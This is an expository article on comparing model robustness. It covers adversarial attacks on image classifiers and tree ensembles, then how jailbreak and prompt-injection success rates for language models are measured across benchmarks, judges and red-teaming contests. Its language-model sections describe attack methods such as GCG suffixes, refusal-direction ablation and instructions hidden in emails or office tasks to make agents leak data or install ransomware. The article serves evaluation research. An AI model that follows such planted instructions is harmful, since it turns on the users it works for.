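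The order changed again with the stronger attack. Two systems that combined SIFT with boosted trees now had lower medians than Inception-v3, at 531 and 579 queries compared with 610. The convolutional surrogate and its patches had helped more against these systems than against a convolutional network, which doesn't fit a simple rule that attacks carry over best to similar architectures. The stronger version changed the starting image and the noise as well as adding a gradient, so the experiment can't show which of these changes made the difference.

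Targeted attacks can also make inaccurate models seem robust. If a model never outputs "chain saw", no attack can make it do so. Brunner therefore removed "chain saw" and "church" as targets, because several systems hardly ever recognised them. But "golf ball" remained, although the system with HOG features and boosted trees recognised only 6% of golf balls. The attack failed on 13% of that system's images, compared with at most 1% for the other two HOG systems. With eight target classes, roughly one image in eight would have had "golf ball" as its target, so the system's poor recognition of golf balls may account for much of its apparent robustness.

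### The effect of 990 extra classes

Brunner then asked whether the network's disadvantage came from its small training set. He took an Inception-v3 classifier trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on the same ten-class task in two ways. In one, he ignored the other 990 outputs and took the highest of the ten. In the other, he kept all 1,000 outputs and treated a prediction of any of the 990 other classes as a sign that something was wrong with the image.

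| Inception-v3 classifier | Clean accuracy | Median queries, no surrogate | Median queries, with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 10 classes | 91% | 1,037 | 610 |
| Trained on 1,000 classes, 10 outputs count | 99% | 1,841 | 834 |
| Trained on 1,000 classes, all outputs count | 80% | 5,987 | 1,421 |

The last two rows have the same architecture and training and differ only in which outputs count, yet without a surrogate the median more than tripled. This effect is larger than any difference between architectures in Brunner's main comparison.

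A targeted attack succeeds only if the target class scores higher than every other class, which means 999 others when all 1,000 outputs count and nine when only ten do. Any image that succeeds against all 1,000 outputs also succeeds against the ten, but the reverse isn't always true. Adding classes therefore cannot reduce the minimal adversarial distance for a targeted attack.

Adding classes can make a model look less robust to an untargeted attack, even though it makes the model look more robust to a targeted one. If the correct class has the highest of all 1,000 scores, it also has the highest of the ten, so the extra classes can only add ways to be wrong. Researchers comparing unlike classifiers therefore need to hold the set of labels and the attacker's goal fixed before they can attribute any difference in robustness to architecture.

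### Decision trees with known distances

Hard-label attacks can often be checked exactly on tree ensembles, but seldom on neural networks. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many decision trees. In a random forest, each tree learns separately, while in boosted trees, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) introduced a hard-label attack that works on both tree ensembles and networks. For each direction it tries, the attack uses repeated halving to find the distance at which the label changes, then tilts the direction to shorten that distance. A small tilt usually changes the distance only slightly, so the search can follow a slope even though the labels change abruptly.

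The attack works well on some networks. Against a convolutional network on MNIST digits, its average L2 distance after about 126,000 queries was 1.01, only 2% above that of the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. On ImageNet, its average distance was still 61% above Carlini–Wagner's after about 237,000 queries.

Trees pose a different problem, because their decision boundaries have corners. Suppose a tree labels a two-pixel picture "night" if the first pixel is at most 0.35 or the second is at most 0.3. For the daytime picture (0.6, 0.8), the minimal adversarial distance is 0.25, reached by darkening the first pixel. A Boundary Attack that starts from (0.6, 0) moves up to (0.6, 0.3), at a distance of 0.5, and gets stuck there. Any small sideways step along the circle around the original raises the second pixel above 0.3, which changes the label to "day". A search over directions gets stuck at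 the same point, because the direction would have to tilt by more than 30 degrees before the distance fell below 0.5. The slack is 2, and more queries won't reduce it unless the attack restarts from somewhere else.

In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) measured the slack on real data. They calculated the exact minimum distance with mixed integer programming, which some verifiers use for neural networks, and compared it with the distances found by two hard-label attacks, HSJA and SignOPT. Some of the researchers who developed the search over directions later developed SignOPT. The table gives average L-infinity distances for boosted trees, with the slack in brackets.

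| Data | Training | Exact minimum | HSJA | SignOPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records | Ordinary | 0.222 | 0.256 (1.2) | 0.258 (1.2) |
| MNIST digits | Ordinary | 0.014 | 0.117 (8.4) | 0.195 (13.9) |
| MNIST digits | Robust | 0.270 | 0.389 (1.4) | 0.513 (1.9) |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Ordinary | 0.013 | 0.065 (5.0) | 0.155 (11.9) |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Robust | 0.076 | 0.154 (2.0) | 0.254 (3.3) |
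| Web spam | Ordinary | 0.0008 | 0.023 (29) | 0.013 (16) |

The best-known figures from the paper, 8.36 and 13.93 times the minimum, apply only to ordinary boosted trees on MNIST. On the breast cancer records, which have ten features, the ensemble had only four trees, and both attacks came within about 16% of the minimum. On web spam, HSJA's average was nearly 29 times the minimum.

On MNIST, robust training increased the exact distance by a factor of 19, but the distance found by HSJA increased by a factor of only 3.3, and the distance found by SignOPT by 2.6. Both hard-label attacks rank the two models correctly, but they greatly underestimate the benefit of the training because their slack is much larger on the ordinary trees.

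A comparison between a network and trees can be even more misleading. SignOPT found an average L2 distance of 1.20 for the ordinary MNIST trees, about 28 times the exact minimum of 0.043. Cheng and colleagues found a distance of 1.01 for their convolutional network, which makes the trees look more robust. The trees would be more robust only if the network's true distance were below 0.043, less than a twentieth of what the Carlini–Wagner attack found. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different attacks, query counts and samples of images, but these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 20.

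Exact distances also allow a check on the ranking of two different kinds of ensemble. Zhang and colleagues ran Cube, a black-box attack that uses scores, on boosted trees and random forests for nine sets of data. By the L-infinity measure, it put the two kinds in the correct order for seven of the nine. It failed on clothing images and on the task of telling the digit 2 from 6:

| Data | Exact, boosted trees | Exact, random forest | Cube, boosted trees | Cube, random forest |
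|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.013 | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.065 | 0.121 | 0.143 | 0.135 |

In both cases, the forest was at least about twice as robust as the boosted trees, but Cube's results put the boosted trees slightly ahead. Cube's slack was 2.2 to 2.9 on the boosted trees and only about 1.1 on the forests, a large enough difference to break the condition for a correct ranking. Cube's two averages are so close that a different sample might have reversed them, particularly as the samples ranged from 50 to 500 images, but even a tie would badly misrepresent a twofold difference in robustness.

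Knowledge of the trees' structure solved the problem. An input ends at one leaf, or end point, of each tree, and the ensemble's prediction depends only on which leaves the input reaches. All inputs that reach the same leaves form a box, and the point in a box nearest to the original input is easy to calculate. Zhang and colleagues' white-box attack starts in a misclassified box, checks the boxes it can reach by changing the leaf of one tree, and moves to the nearest one that is still misclassified. It can therefore cross a corner where small moves would fail. The attack ranked the boosted trees and forests correctly in both cases where Cube had failed. On the ordinary MNIST trees, its slack was 2.07, and it took a quarter of a second per image, compared with 375 seconds for the exact calculation.

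With trees, then, the specialised white-box attack gave the more accurate comparison, and the general one favoured whichever model had the more awkward boundary.

### Architecture and training recipe

A correct ranking of two models still wouldn't show that architecture caused the difference. Early studies reported that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, object that these studies compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, to a transformer with about 86 million. The models had also been trained differently.

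Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of about 22 million weights. Both classified about 77% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. After adversarial training, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of 35.50% under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and ResNet-50 had 26.41%. The team then replaced ResNet-50's ReLU activation function, which has a sharp bend at zero, with GELU, the smooth function that transformers use. ResNet-50's robust accuracy rose to 35.51%, about the same as that of DeiT-S.

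They found much the same with an attack that covers up to a tenth of the picture with four textured patches. The transformer kept an accuracy of 47.7% and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But the transformer had been trained with CutMix, which resembles the attack because it pastes parts of one training picture into another. With CutMix, ResNet-50 reached 49.1%, and with a further kind of image alteration it reached 52.4%. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs could measure the original gap of 28 points accurately, but could not tell that it came from the training.

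Training both models the same way doesn't by itself make the comparison fair. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the transformer's optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, adversarial training collapsed. When they gave the transformer the convolutional network's whole recipe, its accuracy under a 100-step gradient attack fell by 8.4 points. A researcher can use the same recipe for both, which may handicap one architecture, or look for the best recipe for each, in which case the result depends on how thoroughly they search. The dispute over attacks involves a similar choice between using one fixed attack on every model and tailoring the attack to each.

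### Test sets chosen by a model's errors

Some benchmarks test every model on the same difficult pictures instead of attacking it. These benchmarks are black-box and repeatable, and they take little compute. They don't search for adversarial inputs, so their results don't depend on how well a search performs. The choice of pictures can still favour one architecture.

ImageNet-A consists of real photographs of difficult scenes, limited to those that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Selecting images this way can give equally accurate models different scores. Suppose two models each misclassify 200 out of 1,000 photographs, including 120 that both get wrong. If the test set consists of the first model's 200 errors, that model scores 0% and the second scores 40%, because it gets 80 of them right. Choosing the second model's errors would reverse the scores.

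ImageNet-C avoids this problem because it applies 75 standard distortions, such as noise and blur at several strengths, to ordinary test photographs without regard to any model's answers. Bai and colleagues tested their two models on both sets. The ImageNet-C score measures error, so lower is better.

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
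| ResNet-50 | Standard, 100 passes | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Best recipe found, 100 passes | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | 100 passes | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 300 passes | 78.1% | 8.8% | 50.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 300 passes | 80.2% | 17.6% | 45.8 |
| DeiT-S | 300 passes | 79.9% | 19.2% | 42.8 |

The transformer did better on both sets, even when ResNet-50 used the best training recipe the team found. Training ResNet-50 to imitate the transformer's outputs didn't close the gap either. Bai and colleagues conclude that the architecture itself makes a difference on unusual pictures, but not under deliberate attack. The ImageNet-C results support this well, because no model's errors were used to build that dataset.

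The size of the gap on ImageNet-A is less reliable. After 100 passes through the training data, the transformer's accuracy there was nearly four times that of the standard ResNet-50, while its ImageNet-C error was only 17% lower. After 300 passes each, ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same family, scored twice as high as ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, but its ImageNet-C error was only 9% lower. We would expect this if the selection of ImageNet-A images lowered ResNet-50's score the most, although ResNet-101 is also larger and more accurate.

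*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark, applies the idea of a fixed test set to deliberate attacks on detectors that try to tell AI-generated images from real photographs. The researchers altered 24,000 images, some real and some from four image generators, to fool seven detectors at once. With three attack methods and three L-infinity limits, from 8/255 to 32/255, this produced 216,000 adversarial images. Anyone can run a new detector on them without preparing an attack or sending more than one query per image.

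Of the seven detectors, three are based on ResNet-50, three on the image-recognition model CLIP, and one on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design. Eddoubi and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that adversarial images transfer better between detectors with similar architectures. They attacked all seven together to reduce this dependence, and the images lowered the performance of every detector they tested outside the seven. A new detector might still do well either because it is robust or because it has little in common with the seven.

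For this reason, they describe the benchmark as a one-directional test, in which only a failure is conclusive. The scores can identify weak detectors of any architecture, but two detectors that both do well could rank differently under attacks prepared on other surrogates.

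## Comparing language models by attack success rate

Outsiders can't see the weights of many leading language models, so researchers usually compare them by running the same black-box attacks on each model and reporting its attack success rate. A tester can tell at once from an image classifier's label whether an attack has worked, but with a language model, someone has to decide whether the text it returns is harmful.

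### Open and closed models

Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can run and alter these open models on their own computers. Closed models run only on servers that the company controls. A black-box test can cover both kinds, but a closed model's provider can add defences such as filters that screen prompts and answers, as Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Leaderboard*. The test may then measure those defences as well as the model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that tests closed models through their makers' own services and open models locally without safety filters, to imitate what a motivated attacker would face. A closed model can therefore score better than an open one because of its filter, even if the two models would give identical answers to every prompt.

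Access to gradients creates a larger imbalance between open and closed models. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box attack from 2023, appends a string of characters to a harmful request and uses the model's gradients to improve the string. Testers can run it directly only on open models, so for closed models they have to rely on transfer attacks, which reuse strings optimized on other models. A ranking that compares an open model's attack success rate under the direct attack with a closed model's rate under the transferred one will tend to make the closed model look safer, even when both are equally easy to attack.

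A contest run by the security company Gray Swan shows how much a transfer test can miss. In the contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people attacked 13 models by indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The researchers then reran a selection of the successful attacks on every model. None of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on the closed model Claude Opus 4.5. A tester with only the Qwen attacks would have reported a success rate of zero for Opus. But contestants had beaten Opus by querying it directly, and the selection included 44 of their attacks. Against the other models, these 44 attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time.

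Access to the weights also allows attacks that have no black-box version. One is refusal-direction ablation, which removes a pattern linked to refusing from the model's internal activity and can't be used on a closed model without first obtaining its weights. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) attacked two open Llama models with both GCG and ablation. A human annotator found that GCG had succeeded on 4.2% of 520 harmful requests for one model and 5.0% for the other. Ablation's success rate was at least 58 percentage points higher than GCG's according to all eight automatic judges in the study.

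Running the same black-box attacks on every model removes the imbalance in access between open and closed models. This suits a company that wants to know which model best resists hostile prompts. But it understates the risk from open models, because a real attacker can also use the weights. White-box results for open models are therefore worth reporting in a separate column.

### What the rate estimates

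Chouldechova and colleagues compare an attack success rate to the survival rate in a clinical trial, which matters because it estimates the rate for a wider group of patients. They find that comparisons of language models often contain a mistake like comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which a competently run trial would not include.

To say exactly what a rate estimates, they define a threat model with three parts:

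- **The success criterion, s.** For each request P and response R, this gives the correct verdict on whether the response is harmful.
- **The goal distribution, 𝒟.** This is the range of harmful requests the attacker might make, and how likely each one is.
- **The conditions, 𝒞.** These cover everything else that governs the attack, such as what the attacker knows and whether they prepare the attack on the target or on a surrogate.

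If the attacker gets one try per request, the true attack success probability is

α = Pr[s(R; P) = 1],

where P comes from 𝒟 and the attacker obtains R under the conditions 𝒞.

Testers cannot observe α directly, so they estimate it using a finite list of requests in place of 𝒟 and a fallible judge in place of s. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two values of α are worth comparing, and measurement validity means that each rate is a sound measurement of its own α. Comparing a direct attack on an open model with a transferred attack on a closed one fails the test of conceptual coherence because 𝒞 differs.

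### Repeated tries

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, GCG and Generation Exploitation. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The published success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation.

Generation Exploitation drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, which makes 392 per request, and an automatic scorer picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got a single response per request. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

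1 − (1 − p)^K.

A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries and a 98% chance in 392, so comparing attacks that get different numbers of tries can't show which is better. To give GCG 392 tries, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest using 392 of the 500 strings it produces during its search instead of only the last.

They also reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests. With one try per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings. With 49 tries, it rose as the settings became more random. To see how this can happen, consider an extreme case in which 20 of the 100 requests always succeed under one setting and the other 80 never do. The success rate is then 20% with either one try or 49. Under a more random setting, each request might succeed on 20% of tries. The rate with one try is still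 20%, but with 49 tries, practically every request succeeds at least once.

Repeating a request can work almost as well as using an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a study of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times with highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but a jailbreak tested with many tries should at least beat repetition.

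The number of tries per request can also reverse a ranking of models. Suppose model A always complies with 5% of requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 2% chance of complying on each try, whatever the request. With one try per request, B looks safer because its attack success rate is 2%, compared with 5% for A. With 100 tries, A's rate is still 5%, but B's rises to about 87%.

Figures for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that real models fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's finding that strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The model probably resists some attacks far better than others, and a single-attempt rate can't show that variation.

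The contest results depend heavily on what is counted. Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, but contestants succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Dziemian and colleagues divide the number of successes by all conversations, including those that contestants never submitted for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 conversations but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

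Attack success rates also depend on whether the attacker may continue the conversation. Cisco attacked 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations over several turns. The success rates for Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast were more than 54 percentage points higher in conversations, while the rates for three Amazon Nova models were lower in conversations. Grok 4.1 Fast's rate in conversations was about 45 points lower with reasoning mode on, so the model's name alone doesn't identify which version Cisco tested.

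Companies' own reports don't give comparable attack success rates. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 gives prompt injection success rates for different numbers of attempts, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gives a single score on known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

### Requests that do no harm

An attack success rate can also mislead when the requests don't clearly violate the policies they are meant to test. The 160 requests in the jailbreak study were supposed to violate the usage policies of major providers. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues say no reasonable reading of those policies forbids answering it. They also checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. Answering would clearly have violated the policy in one case and clearly not in two,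 and the other seven were borderline. The jailbreak study had treated answers in this category as violations and reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

A model that refused every request, even harmless ones, would come first on a list like this. Artificial Analysis guards against that by also testing each model on harmless requests about the same subjects. Its score combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on the first.

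### Errors by the judge

Even with suitable requests and equal numbers of tries, the judge can distort the result. Let t be the judge's true positive rate, the share of harmful responses that it flags. Let f be its false positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. If a fraction α of a model's responses are harmful, the judge correctly flags tα of all responses. It also flags f(1 − α) by mistake. The expected success rate is the sum:

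E[ASR] = tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally unsafe and the judge is equally accurate on both. Half of each system's responses are harmful, and the judge is right 80% of the time. The reported rates are nevertheless 14 points apart:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's true positive rate (t) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
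| Judge's false positive rate (f) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected reported rate | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

The judge misses more harmful responses from A and raises more false alarms about B. A tester who knows both error rates for each system can undo the distortion by solving the formula for α:

α = (ASR − f) / (t − f).

For both A and B, this gives 0.30/0.60, the true value of 0.5. The tester has to measure the error rates separately for each system, which Chouldechova and colleagues say studies rarely do.

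If t and f are the same for both systems, the expected gap between their scores is (t − f)(α_B − α_A). A judge that is better than chance (t > f) therefore preserves their order on average but shrinks the gap.

Judges' error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but seldom made this mistake with other models. The attack can also affect the errors. Attacks that append meaningless strings may lead a model to produce garbled or invented answers, which common judges sometimes count as successes.

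### One judge for everyone

HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) was an early attempt to make success rates comparable by having every study use the same judge, a classifier that labels whether a response is an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour. HarmBench belongs to an earlier generation of tests that attacked chat models with single prompts, but researchers still use its classifier.

A shared judge helps because researchers seldom say what they count as harmful. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models, 66 of which reported attack success rates. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took their definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model.

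Using the same judge for every model can still make a comparison unfair. Wan and colleagues applied eight judges, including HarmBench's, to the same responses from Llama 2 and Llama 3 under GCG, and compared the judges' verdicts with the annotator's labels. The table shows results for two of the judges, with counts calculated from the published rates and error totals.

| Judge | Llama 2: successes found, of 22 | Llama 2: false alarms | Llama 2: reported rate | Llama 3: successes found, of 26 | Llama 3: false alarms | Llama 3: reported rate |
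|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 22 | – | 4.2% | 26 | – | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 17 | 6 | 4.4% | 10 | 0 | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7 | 11 | 3.5% | 6 | 34 | 7.7% |

The annotator and six of the eight judges put the attack success rates for Llama 2 and Llama 3 within one percentage point of each other. HarmBench's classifier made Llama 3 look more than twice as safe as Llama 2. It detected 77% of the successful attacks on Llama 2 but only 38% of those on Llama 3, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look less than half as safe as Llama 2, and most of its false alarms about Llama 3 were refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

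After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between the models was statistically significant only when measured with OpenAI Moderation. The "true" rates also depend on the rules used by the one person who labeled the responses. For weapons and hacking, the annotator counted any response that supplied steps, even if they wouldn't work. For fake news, the response had to be capable of doing harm.

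The attack success rate also depends on the threshold for counting a response as a success. One judge in the study scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

A tester can often check what an AI agent did instead of judging what it wrote. *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, used both methods. On average, a model judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful and a rule-based check counted 15.4%. The benchmark also recorded a rate of only 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but this was because a spending limit had cut the model's runs short, a problem that even an accurate judge could not have corrected.

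Some tests compare each model with itself. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first unaltered and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The share of responses judged unsafe rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. Maple and colleagues found that their model judges tended to flag safe responses as unsafe. If the judges do this at the same rate f in both conditions, subtracting the first share from the second cancels these errors. The result is still smaller than the true difference, which is multiplied by t − f, where t is the rate at which the judges flag unsafe responses.

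For three of the eight models, the jailbreaks lowered the rate of unsafe responses. Such a model may be robust, or it may have failed to understand the rewritten requests. It may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests.

### Jailbreaks across four companies

Timm and colleagues, who work with the research organisation FAR.AI, compared closed models from four companies in July 2026. They combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They used 360 harmful requests covering five types of threat (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber). They eliminated weak attacks in a smaller first round, then tested the rest on the full list of requests. They call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of the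 five areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The design does well on the first condition, because every model faced the same attacks, requests and definition of success. The settings differed slightly in the first round, where Claude and GPT ran at a medium reasoning level and the other two models at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference worked against Claude and GPT, which still did best.

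All the attacks were static, meaning they didn't adapt to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because of their cost, but note that these can be especially effective against the most robust models. The zero success rates for Claude and GPT therefore don't show which is safer, or how either would fare against an attacker who keeps adapting.

The team labelled 600 responses by hand to check the second condition. The automatic judge had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. Its miss rates were similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3, an earlier version (23.0%), so judge error probably doesn't explain the gap between those two companies. For Claude and GPT, the team checked older versions that were seldom jailbroken, so there were few real jailbreaks for estimating a miss rate.

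A miss rate of this size also makes the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If the errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that truly succeeded on 90% of requests would score

0.764 × 0.90 + 0.023 × 0.10 ≈ 0.69,

and wouldn't count as universal. In biology, where the judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks, even one that always succeeded would score about 67%. The errors can't be quite that even, because the team did find ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. Still, the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, and a zero may hide jailbreaks that work most of the time.

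Where the differences are large, no plausible judge error would reverse the order of the models. For example, 385 of 500 attacks on one model were universal jailbreaks, while none were on another.

### Prompt injection in office work

*FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, covers newer models and a different kind of attack. It plants hostile instructions in realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The instructions are meant to make the agent leak data or install ransomware. PromptArmor tested 22 models, all at medium effort, and the table shows seven of them.

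| Model | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

A third of these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test. The results don't conflict, because FAR.AI measured whether the model would help a malicious user, while PromptArmor measured whether an outsider could turn it against an honest user. The goals and success criteria differ, so each rate estimates a different α, and averaging them into one "security score" would hide what each measured.

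The models in the benchmark are largely comparable because they were tested on the same tasks and attacks. The "medium effort" setting is less comparable, since each company decides how much reasoning it allows. PromptArmor lists deterministic verification, a fixed check on what the agent did, among its methods, so the uneven errors of a model judge are less of a concern here.

The intervals may be too narrow. Each of the 22 published rates equals a whole number out of 210, which is consistent with 42 test cases run five times each. The intervals are about as wide as they would be for 200 independent tests. But five runs of the same case are likely to give similar results, and in the worst case the benchmark has only 42 independent results per model. The interval for Claude Fable 5.2 would then be about ±9 points instead of ±4.2. Grok 4.5 would still be far behind, but the order of the top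 four would be uncertain.

### Contests with human attackers

Human attackers can adapt to each model. NIST, the US standards agency, describes contests between human attackers as a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under pressure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. Across the 24 ranked models, the success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

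When attackers adapt, they don't give every model the same test. In the earlier contest, participants chose their own targets and could carry a successful idea from one model to the next, and a few skilled people had a large influence. Dziemian and colleagues reduced this bias by hiding the models' names and shuffling their order for each participant. Most models attracted 130 to 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. This supports the broad ranking, but the researchers warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use, partly because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

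The order of the models changed somewhat when the researchers reran successful attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the contest by a wide margin, but in the rerun 45% of the attacks succeeded against it, compared with 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. The researchers had chosen at most nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, so most of the set came from the less robust models and reflects their weaknesses more than those of the strongest models.

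### What one success proves

Chouldechova and colleagues criticize comparisons of attack success rates, not red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws. One harmful answer is still an "existence proof" that the model can give it, with no need for a goal distribution, a matching number of tries or a second model. That proof may be all a developer needs to start fixing the flaw.

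FAR.AI's minimum standard works similarly. A model that fails against widely known jailbreaks lacks defences that other companies already use, whatever the exact attack success rate.

One successful attack can also matter more than another. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade each jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A company could use these grades to decide which flaw to fix first without estimating an attack success rate.

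One successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable, but someone has to read the response to confirm that the attack succeeded. Many of the Llama 3 responses that OpenAI Moderation flagged as successes were refusals. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. The first success still shows that the attack can work, but estimating how often it works takes repeated runs on the same model.

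## Repeating a test on a deployed system

Estimating how often an attack works takes many runs, and each run has to test the same system. When a model runs on a company's servers, the tester can't ensure this. The company may update the model, add a filter, send some requests to a different model or withdraw the service.

People repeat tests for different reasons, and each reason requires something different to stay the same:

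- **Rerunning a test on the same service.** The service must not change between the two runs.
- **Getting the same result from another provider of the same model.** Both providers must run the model in the same way.
- **Checking a published result years later.** The model must still exist, and the report must contain enough detail for someone to rebuild the test.

### Identical requests with different answers

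Language models usually pick their words partly at random. A model computes a raw score for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It divides these scores by the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness, and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax formula. If only two tokens are possible and their raw scores are 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73% of the time at temperature 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at temperature 0.1. At temperature zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token, so identical requests should get identical answers.

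Repeating a test on a deployed system often gives a different result, even when the results should match. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because rounding removes each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101 because 100.8 rounds up.

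The order in which a server does the additions depends on how busy it is. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide the work depends on the size of the batch. A user can't see or control how many other people are sending requests. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in their scores can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

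To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

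Such differences can prevent an exact rerun of an attack that learns from earlier answers, because one changed answer can change every later query. They matter less for a success rate averaged over many runs. A tester can eliminate them by running an open model on their own computers, but with a closed service can only measure them, by running the same test twice in quick succession.

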